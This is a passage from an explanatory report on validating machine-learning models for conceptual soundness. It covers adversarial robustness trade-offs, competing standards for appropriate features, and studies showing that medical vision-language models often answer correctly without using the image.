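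They repeated the relabelling experiment with changes designed to fool only the original network. The new networks learned almost nothing useful, with an accuracy on ordinary pictures of 11.3% when the labels were random and 7.8% when they followed a fixed rule. These changes were also fragile. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour shift of the kind used in training, the original network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the pictures, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

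The necessity argument is much stronger for these bugs, because a network that changes its answer in response to a pattern that predicts nothing is responding to something irrelevant, whichever definition of conceptual soundness a validator uses.

How often a validator would find them depends on how large a change the attack can make. About 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affected the copies when the limit was 3/255, but only 0.2% did when it was 8/255. The larger limit still allows the smaller changes, but the attack seems to mostly alter predictive patterns when it can. A validator who tests only at 8/255 could therefore miss the clearest evidence against the model.

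### A robust model can still use the ball

Local robustness would not be sufficient for conceptual soundness even if it were necessary. Suppose a classifier scores how green the greenest patch of a picture is, from 0 to 1, and outputs "dog" if the score is above 0.5. Pictures with a tennis ball score about 0.8, and pictures without one score about 0.2. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can move the score by only about 0.03, so no such change can alter the output. The classifier is therefore locally robust on all these pictures, even though it labels a cat with a tennis ball as a dog.

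Training a model to resist small adversarial changes can increase its reliance on spurious features. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture and trains the network on the result. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a linear model to explain why this reliance can increase, and a simplified version shows the idea.

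Let the dog's shape and the ball each have a value of +1 in pictures of dogs and −1 in pictures of cats. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the shape and 0 on the ball gives a dog a score of 1. So does a model that puts 0.5 on each. An attacker who can make a change of size ε, measured with p = 2, can lower the score by

ε × √(w₁² + w₂²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. This is ε for the first model but only about 0.71ε for the second. Using the ball makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features.

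With p = ∞, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, which lowers the score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|). This equals ε for both models. Relying on the ball then helps only if the ball is a stronger signal than the shape. For example, if the ball's values were +3 and −3, a weight of 1/3 on the ball alone would give the same score, and the attacker could lower it by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with p = 2 and ten with p = ∞. On *Noise or Signal*, the gap in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the p = 2 models but only five of the p = ∞ models. Random backgrounds cut the accuracy of one p = 2 ResNet-50 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the gap was larger for all ten p = 2 models and six of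 the p = ∞ models.

On pictures with added noise or blur, which keep their usual backgrounds, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ordinary pictures. It fell further on ObjectNet, where the usual backgrounds are missing. These networks are less accurate in general, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the larger drop. The result supports the explanation that they rely more on context, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

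Given this evidence, a validator can't treat robustness as a sign that a model ignores backgrounds. We can't conclude that every robust model relies more on backgrounds, because the evidence is much stronger for p = 2 than for p = ∞ and all 20 models are ResNets.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A robust model can also fail to change its answer when it should. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make a picture look like something else to a human but leave the model's answer the same. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which models could resist fairly large changes.

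One of these models came with a proof that it would still give at least 87% of the test pictures their original labels if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. For 88% of the edited pictures, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the humans on only 12% of the edited pictures. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its answer even when an edit had turned a 3 into a 5.

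An automatic version of the attack changed the human label less often. On the pictures where it succeeded, an ordinary network agreed with the humans 51% of the time, and five robust models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

The obvious reply is that the limit was too large. Mangal and colleagues accept that a model shouldn't be expected to keep its answer when a visible change alters the meaning of a picture. They defend robustness to tiny changes as a minimum requirement, partly because nobody can formally specify when two pictures mean the same thing.

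A small enough limit would avoid most of these cases, but no single limit suits every picture. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image by the same amount, measured with p = 2, as adding noise that nobody would notice. They also prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

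The problem affects photographs as well as handwritten digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that a standard attack had altered. They scored only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fitted their original labels. A model with a perfect score on such a test would be ignoring some changes that matter to people.

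### What the requirement would cost

No current image classifier comes close to perfect accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records accuracy on ordinary pictures and under strong attacks. Its best CIFAR-10 model scores 93.68% on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. A normally trained network scores 94.78% and 0.0%. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model scores 75.22% on ordinary pictures and 42.66% under attack.

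A validator who required local robustness on every test picture would therefore have to reject all of these models. If the validator instead required 70% accuracy under attack, five of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list would pass, and none on the CIFAR-100 list would.

Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with published results for ordinary networks. The last column of the table uses only models that had a published result for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

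| Test and limit | Models | Average accuracy, ordinary pictures | Average accuracy under attack | Points lost on ordinary pictures, same architecture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, p = ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, p = ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is right 96% of the time, losing 7.9 points would roughly triple its errors. These averages include many older models, and the best recent ones lose less. But the leading CIFAR-10 model also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so comparing it with an ordinary network trained without them probably understates the loss of accuracy.

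The loss may be avoidable. Mangal and colleagues argue that if pictures of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and locally robust, and its robustness is easy to prove. But this doesn't give developers a way to train it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* estimates that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with 2024 methods would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

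Checking the requirement also takes a lot of computation. Running attacks takes relatively little, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would work. One model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, which would have put it in first place, but a different attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

A proof of local robustness avoids this problem but can be slow. According to Mangal and colleagues, leading methods for checking a finished model could need up to five minutes per picture to settle 80% of cases, even for a small network. At that rate, checking 10,000 pictures on one machine could take almost 35 days and leave at least 2,000 undecided. Mangal and colleagues therefore recommend building the proof into training, which makes checking much faster, but a validator who receives a finished model cannot do this.

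These drawbacks may be worth accepting for security, for example if criminals could alter the pictures a model receives. But a validator who mainly wants to know whether a classifier uses the dog or the ball would probably learn more from a few hundred pictures of dogs without balls and cats with balls.

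## Who decides which features are appropriate, and do such features predict better?

Most people would agree that a model shouldn't identify dogs by the presence of a tennis ball. But reasonable people disagree about whether a bank should use a borrower's postcode, even if it helps predict whether they will repay a loan. They disagree partly about what "appropriate" means, because people judge features by at least four standards.

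### Four standards

One standard is whether experts recognise the feature as relevant to the task. Experts can apply this standard before outcomes are known, and can draw on knowledge that isn't in the training data. For example, a radiologist knows that a metal marker is not a sign of pneumonia, however well it predicts the label. Mangal and colleagues' definition of conceptual soundness relies on such recognition.

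A more demanding standard is that the feature causes the outcome, meaning that changing the feature, and nothing else, would change the outcome. Causes are attractive because they should still predict the outcome when the surroundings change. For example, heavy debt makes a loan harder to repay in any town. Nastl and Hardt (2024) also give a mathematical argument for them in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* If a model includes every direct cause of the outcome, and the process that produces the outcome stays the same, no other model has a smaller worst-case error across all the ways the features could change.

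Others ask whether a feature's relationship to the outcome holds across settings, such as hospitals, regions or years. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made this a goal of training. In the notation of *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a summary Φ of the input meets the standard if one classifier w is the best possible in every setting e:

w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e.

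Here Rᵉ is the average loss in setting e, and the minimum is over all the classifiers w̄ that could use the summary. The tennis ball fails the check because it usually indicates a dog on the toy website but doesn't help identify the animal in the shelter. Anyone with data from several settings can run this check without a theory of why the feature works. But according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee that the result will extend to new settings covers only linear models and requires sufficiently varied training settings.

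Finally, law or policy may determine which features a model can use. A legislature might forbid a feature because using it would be unfair, even if experts recognise the feature, it causes the outcome and it predicts that outcome everywhere. The argument for this standard is that the public wants more from a lender than accuracy, and that lenders shouldn't judge their own fairness.

### A postcode in a loan application

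Suppose a bank lends in a town with one large factory, and most of the factory's workers live in the same postcode. In that postcode 9% of borrowers default, compared with 4% elsewhere. When the bank compares people with the same income and debt, the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.

| Standard | Question about the postcode | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recognition | Can loan officers explain why it matters? | Yes, because the factory's workers could all lose their jobs at once |
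| Causation | Would a borrower's risk change if she moved across town and kept her job? | Probably not |
| Stability | Has the 2-point gap held from year to year? | Only in years when the factory was struggling |
| Permission | Do the rules allow it? | Perhaps not, if the postcode largely separates one ethnic group from another |

The loan officers would keep the postcode, while someone who insisted on causal features would replace it with the borrower's employer. Different facts could reverse either answer. For example, if the postcode were on a flood plain and repair bills were driving people into default, moving house would lower a borrower's risk.

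The stability test is hard to apply fully to a postcode because a postcode exists in only one place. The bank can compare its effect across years but not across regions, and what the model has learned about this postcode won't help in a town the bank has yet to enter.

Whether a feature is legally appropriate depends on who writes the rules. The OCC's 1997 test, now rescinded, required a statistical relationship and an understandable one, so the explanation about the factory might have been enough. If a regulator banned postcodes outright, evidence about factories wouldn't matter.

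A feature can be a cause of an outcome and still be one that a model should not be allowed to use. Nastl and Hardt count disability, race and sex among the causes of unemployment. They include disability partly because many employers are unwilling to hire disabled people. A bank that used disability to predict default on the same grounds would pass the employers' discrimination on to disabled borrowers.

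A bank has to follow the rules on permitted features whatever its data show. The other three standards are partly predictions about how well a model will work in the future, and researchers can test those predictions.

### Sixteen tests of causal features

The 2024 survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* makes the common claim that causal features tend to remain stable across settings. If so, a model that uses only causal features should lose less accuracy in a new setting.

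Nastl and Hardt tested the claim on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with named variables, such as age or years of education, so the researchers could consult published research on which variables affect the outcome. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A broader "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly influenced the outcome, or that might both influence it and be influenced by it. For diabetes, they classed former smoking as causal. They classed current diet as arguably causal because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis.

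For each task they trained models in some settings and held back another. The table gives six examples.

| Outcome to predict | Setting held back | Causal features | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voted in a presidential election | The US South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Unemployment | People with no high-school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 5 | 14 | 18 |
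| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Income level | Other US regions | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them by accuracy in the original settings. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were at least as accurate as the others, within the margin of error, in both the original settings and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal set likewise did at least as well as those that used the causal set in every task.

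The causal models didn't maintain their accuracy better either. In seven tasks, it fell significantly more than that of the models with all features. It fell less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the causal models gave nearly everyone the most common answer. A small drop in accuracy doesn't by itself make a model good, since a model that ignores its inputs is also very stable.

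Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods, including invariant risk minimization, that are designed to find stable or causal relationships. On the eight tasks with enough data, none improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Software designed to automatically discover causes also did poorly. One program listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is much more likely to be a result.

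They then removed causal features one at a time, and for 14 of the tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of all the features. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so lacked the same feature, the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill obviously affects whether a student gets the answer right and is among the clearest causes in the whole study, but the mix of skills differed a lot between schools.

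The comparison is uneven, though. The hospital task compares five causal features with 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. These results show that models predict worse when most of the available information is discarded. Comparing causal features with an equal number of non-causal ones would be a more informative test of whether causes are better features.

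### Were these the right causes?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they found that many of the supposedly causal features were the ones whose relationship to the outcome changed most between settings. For income, these included place of birth and race. The relationship hardly changed for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had not called causal. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some features were wrongly labelled as causes or the data left out something important.

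The second explanation seems likely for place of birth. Under causal theory, a relationship is sure to be stable only when the model includes all the causes. Being born abroad may affect income in every state, but the size of the effect could depend on a person's occupation, language and legal status. The mix of these differs between states, so the effect of place of birth could differ too.

This reply defends the theory but doesn't help a validator much. Nastl and Hardt claimed only that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. A validator also has to choose features using published research and incomplete records. Machlanski and colleagues' check compares a feature's behaviour in the old and new settings, so she can't use it until she has outcomes from the new one.

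Their other objection is that the shifts were too small. They illustrate it with a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of other features, and s controls how r relates to the outcome. In training s is 1. The model with all the features predicts better if s stays at 1, but the model with only x predicts better if s flips to −1.

A little algebra shows where the advantage changes hands. Assume plenty of training data, noise with a variance of 1, and no correlation between x and r, and let V be the variance of b·r. The average squared errors are then

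all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V

x only: 1 + s²V.

The full model is better whenever s is above ½. In this example, the relationship has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r pays off. (The formula treats r as if it helped to produce y, which is an odd way to represent a non-causal feature. The simulation is really about stable and unstable features, whatever their causal status.)

Other work also found that the shift has to be large. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed for new settings significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

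In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the features and the outcome. For instance, each US state has its own rules on who can receive food stamps. If a model doesn't include the rules, a feature that reveals the state can stand in for them, even though it would look spurious in a list of the model's features. Reddy and colleagues also show that without such stand-ins a model can learn the wrong direction for a relationship. In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature within every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls.

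Slides for the later conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, list accuracy in new settings for the same three kinds of feature set. XGBoost combines many decision trees to make its predictions. The last two methods in the table search for relationships that hold across settings.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
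| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal set does worst in every row, but the arguably causal set beats the full set by 0.5 to 1.2 points for three of the five methods. A validator who removed only the features that nobody could defend as causes would have lost little accuracy, and sometimes gained some. Keeping only the features whose causal role is almost certain would have reduced accuracy much more.

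### Useful symptoms and fragile ones

Features that the outcome causes can still help predict it, just as symptoms help doctors diagnose a disease. Nastl and Hardt studied five tasks with features that the outcome probably causes, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes. On their own, these features predicted no better than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks.

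A symptom helps predict a disease as long as the disease keeps producing it in the same way. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model that moves to a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different on darker skin, so its relationship to cancer changes, while another may look the same. A model that uses only the causes of skin cancer is safe from this change but ignores both symptoms. Adding the unchanged symptom may make the model more accurate while keeping it safe, but it is hard to know in advance which symptom will change.

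A small number of labelled cases from the new population can show whether adding the symptom improves prediction there. Suppose one model uses only the causes, another adds the symptom, and their errors in the new population differ by Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that the number of local cases needed to pick the better one reliably grows in proportion to 1/Δ, so halving the difference doubles the number. A few cases are enough when the symptom has changed a lot, because the difference is then large. If it has changed only slightly, a hospital might never collect enough cases to tell which model is better, but choosing the worse one would add little error.

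Non-causal features are dangerous when someone can break their link to the outcome. Nastl and Hardt treat having health insurance as a result of diabetes, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get cover. If a government insured everyone, insurance status would no longer help predict who has diabetes, although the disease would be unchanged. Treating high blood pressure much earlier could also weaken its link to diabetes, because fewer people with diabetes would show it. The asthma rule was fragile in the same way because it depended on extra treatment.

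Changes in record-keeping can also make a model less accurate. Nastl and Hardt describe models that other researchers trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw records became significantly less accurate. Other models used measurements that experts had grouped, so that different ways of recording the same bodily quantity counted as one feature, and these held up surprisingly well. This is some of the best evidence that expert judgement about features can improve predictions, although the experts decided how to combine measurements, not which to discard.

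### The case for judging by performance alone

If the full set of features usually predicts at least as well, a validator might stop asking which features are appropriate and measure only accuracy. Leo Breiman, a statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant, defended this position in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which divides statisticians into two cultures. One starts with a theory of how the data arose and fits a model based on it. The other treats that process as unknown and looks for the procedure that predicts best on test data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first group, and thought they had drawn many questionable conclusions from poorly fitting models.

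Breiman's best argument against theory-led modelling is that the data often support many theories equally well. Five variables can be chosen from 30 in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the best while implying that different variables matter. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. A validator who approves one of these models because its variables make sense may be accepting an explanation that equally accurate models contradict.

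Accuracy can also suffer when people insist on models they understand. In a letter-recognition task, a single decision tree, which anyone can read, misclassified 12.4% of the letters. A forest, which combines the votes of many trees, misclassified only 3.4%, but nobody could follow how it produced its answers. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

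His own projects did not fully follow this advice. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds, he researched what experts knew about the signs that chlorine leaves in laboratory measurements and turned it into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree. He judged these features by the tree's accuracy on test data, which was 95%.

Medicine provides another argument for judging models by their performance, and some critics have called the preference for interpretable but less accurate medical models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it's still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. But treatments based on plausible theories have hurt patients. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked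 as well. If doctors can use a drug because it works, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate diagnostic model because nobody can justify its features.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers have reason to take this preference seriously. An accurate model doesn't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it. This is a reason to make models understandable, but an understandable model can still rely on inappropriate features.

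A more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs is that accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence than a drug trial. In a trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, usually at random, which shows that the drug causes the improvement even if nobody knows how. The equivalent for a diagnostic model would be a trial that compares what happens to patients whose doctors use the model and patients whose doctors don't. A model that passed such a trial would have a good claim to approval even if its features were puzzling.

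Even a good trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his approach makes one assumption, that all the data come from the same unknown distribution. David Cox, replying in the same journal, accepted that pure prediction is sometimes best, as in short-term economic forecasting. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the number of cancers if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A test set drawn from current practice can't show whether such a prediction is accurate.

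Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, similarly complains in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that Breiman gives no advice to anyone who wants a model to guide policy. But Pearl is happy to leave the prediction itself to an algorithm that nobody can interpret, once a causal model has established what to estimate and how to correct for bias.

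Performance evidence is therefore most convincing when conditions change slowly and mistakes show up quickly. A flood forecaster finds out within days whether a forecast was right and can adjust the model. A bank may wait two years to learn whether its loans were good, and by then it will have made many more loans, so it has much more reason to ask in advance which of its model's features could stop being predictive.

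### The right features for the wrong target

All four standards concern how a feature relates to an outcome, not whether the outcome is the right one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case where the outcome was the problem. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

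The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how much care they needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. The health system spends $2,500 a year per condition on the first patient, for a total of $10,000. It spends $1,800 per condition on the second, who finds it harder to get appointments, for a total of $7,200. If the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000, it will take the first patient and turn away the second, who would need a fifth condition to qualify. Predicting cost more accurately would make that outcome more certain.

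Better features would not have fixed this. A doctor would consider a patient's diagnoses, test results and past treatment relevant, and illness does cause spending. The relationship between these features and cost might hold in every hospital in the country. Even a model that never used race could have the same fault, because the costs it learns to predict already reflect the lower spending. Difficulty in getting appointments is a core feature for that model, since it directly affects what a patient will cost.

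The broader supervisory review is more likely to catch the error, because developers must justify any proxy. But they could easily defend cost, which is in every billing record and generally rises with illness. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare patients with equal scores using a direct measure of their health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

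## Can the criterion be applied to large language models?

Developers build a large language model by training a network to predict text, usually on an enormous collection of documents, and then training it further to follow instructions. Vision-language models also accept pictures. A bank may use one of these models to summarise loan files, and a hospital may use the same model to answer questions about X-rays.

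Conceptual soundness is harder to judge for language models because the definition refers to a model's intended task, and language models have many. A model needs a borrower's name to address a letter, but the name shouldn't affect its judgement of whether the borrower can repay, so whether the name is a core or spurious feature depends on the task.

The validator who questioned the hour of a loan application had a list of variables to work from. A language model has no such list, because its input is whatever text the user supplies. It may have millions of internal features, too many for anyone to review one at a time. Outsiders also know only part of the training data, so they can't rule out that it included a test question.

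A validator can still apply the criterion to one use of the model, defined by the model version, instructions, inputs and outputs. For summaries of loan files, "appropriate to the task" could mean that each statement in a summary depends on the passage of the file that supports it, not on the borrower's name, the order of the documents or what loan files usually contain. A model that meets the criterion for this use might not meet it for ranking applicants.

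Under this definition, the validator has to find out which parts of the input affect the output. Most of the relevant work comes from medicine, where researchers have removed or altered the pictures that accompany a question.

### Medical questions without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows accuracy with and without images for the five strongest models.

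| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | Image needed, with | Image needed, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

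The JAMA results do not necessarily indicate bad features, because a written case history may contain enough information for a diagnosis, and a doctor might also do well without the picture. The 175 questions are more troubling because their text often contains little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Four of the models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the right response.

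Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0% once all four wrong options had been replaced. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because unrelated options are easy to rule out from the image. GPT-5's success without images therefore depended on the original wrong options. Either the model could infer the correct option from the set of options, or it had seen the question and its options during training.

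These tests reveal a weakness in the questions, but they don't show that GPT-5 ignores images when they are provided. Its accuracy on the 175 questions was 28.6 percentage points higher with the image, so at least 43% of its correct answers depended on the image, and the others may have too.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary use. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original versions and 51.7% on the altered ones. They attribute the drop to brittle reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it often followed the new image. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that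 the new images may have been harder to interpret.

Newer models gave similar results when researchers removed the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy.

That percentage overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test where a model scores 70% with images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy.

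In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result. The questions evidently contained enough clues for a high score without any medical image, and the held-out questions shared those clues, as in the tennis ball example.

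Developers sometimes screen for such clues by asking a model to guess without the image and discarding the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many clues. GPT-5.1 did much worse when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without saying so. They also found that naming the dataset in the question significantly raised accuracy, which suggests the models had learned patterns specific to each dataset.

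The extent of the problem depends on the test. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images cut the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models generally did better without the image than without the question text, and beat chance even with only the answer options.

### Changing only the evidence

Removing a picture takes away all its features at once, and the model may then refuse to answer, guess, or answer as if it had seen a picture. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead swapped the picture for another patient's. They tested eight systems with downloadable weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two received only the text, and one received only the X-ray.

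For questions about whether a finding was present, they made two swaps. One replacement X-ray had the same correct answer as the original and the other had the opposite answer. Among the questions a system had first got right, they calculated

(share of answers that change when the correct answer changes) − (share that change when it doesn't).

A system scores zero if it ignores the X-ray or changes its answers at random. Gemma 4 changed about 54% of its answers when the correct answer changed and 22% when it didn't, so it was using the X-ray to some extent. For Mistral Small 4, the shares were 15.0% and 13.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

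Accuracy did not reliably separate these cases. One of the systems that received no X-rays scored 55.3% over all questions, higher than Mistral Small 4 or LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on that group.

Swapping patients also changes the body, the scanner and the position. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, made a much smaller change. They used software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and fill the gap with matching tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. They then asked whether the image showed the finding and calculated

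evidence gap = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit).

"Denied" means the model answered "absent" or declined to decide. If a model denied the finding in 60% of the erased images and 12% of the control images, its gap would be 0.48. The gap would be zero for a model that answered "absent" whenever it detected editing.

Gurram and colleagues tested nine commercial models from late 2026. The table shows four of them, plus a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and MedScope-4B, which the team made by training Qwen3.5-4B on edited images.

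| Model | Correct when lesion is present | Still reports erased lesion | Reports a finding in unedited, lesion-free image | Evidence gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
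| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

When Gurram and colleagues replaced the whole image with plain grey, none of the nine commercial models reported a lesion, and all nine returned a request for a better image. These models would have passed a test that only blanked out the image. The older models in *Mirage* might also have done better if they had been able to return such a request, so the two studies don't show how much models have improved.

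The erased images are imperfect evidence because some questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and "yes" could be correct if the image showed a different abnormality. Questions that named the finding avoid this problem, and the nine models still reported the erased lesion in 37.7% to 53.5% of the cases where such questions were used.

Some erasures also failed. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images were edited, looked at 36 of the edited images and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported the lesion 43.3% of the time (95% interval, 31.7% to 56.1%). The sample is small, and more radiologists have yet to finish reading the images, but failed erasures evidently don't explain the whole result. The models may be responding to tissue or instruments that usually accompany a lesion.

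MedScope-4B seems to have learned to depend on the lesion, but its improvement did not carry over to ordinary colonoscopy images. Gurram and colleagues tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from one patient's video, with a polyp in only one of the frames. The model's evidence gap was 0.243, no better than the original model's. A validator who used only edited images would have approved a repair that did not work on unedited ones. A later version, also trained on unedited images, had a gap of 0.612 at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

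### What stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If this text accurately described how the model reached its answer, a validator could read it to find out which inputs the model used.

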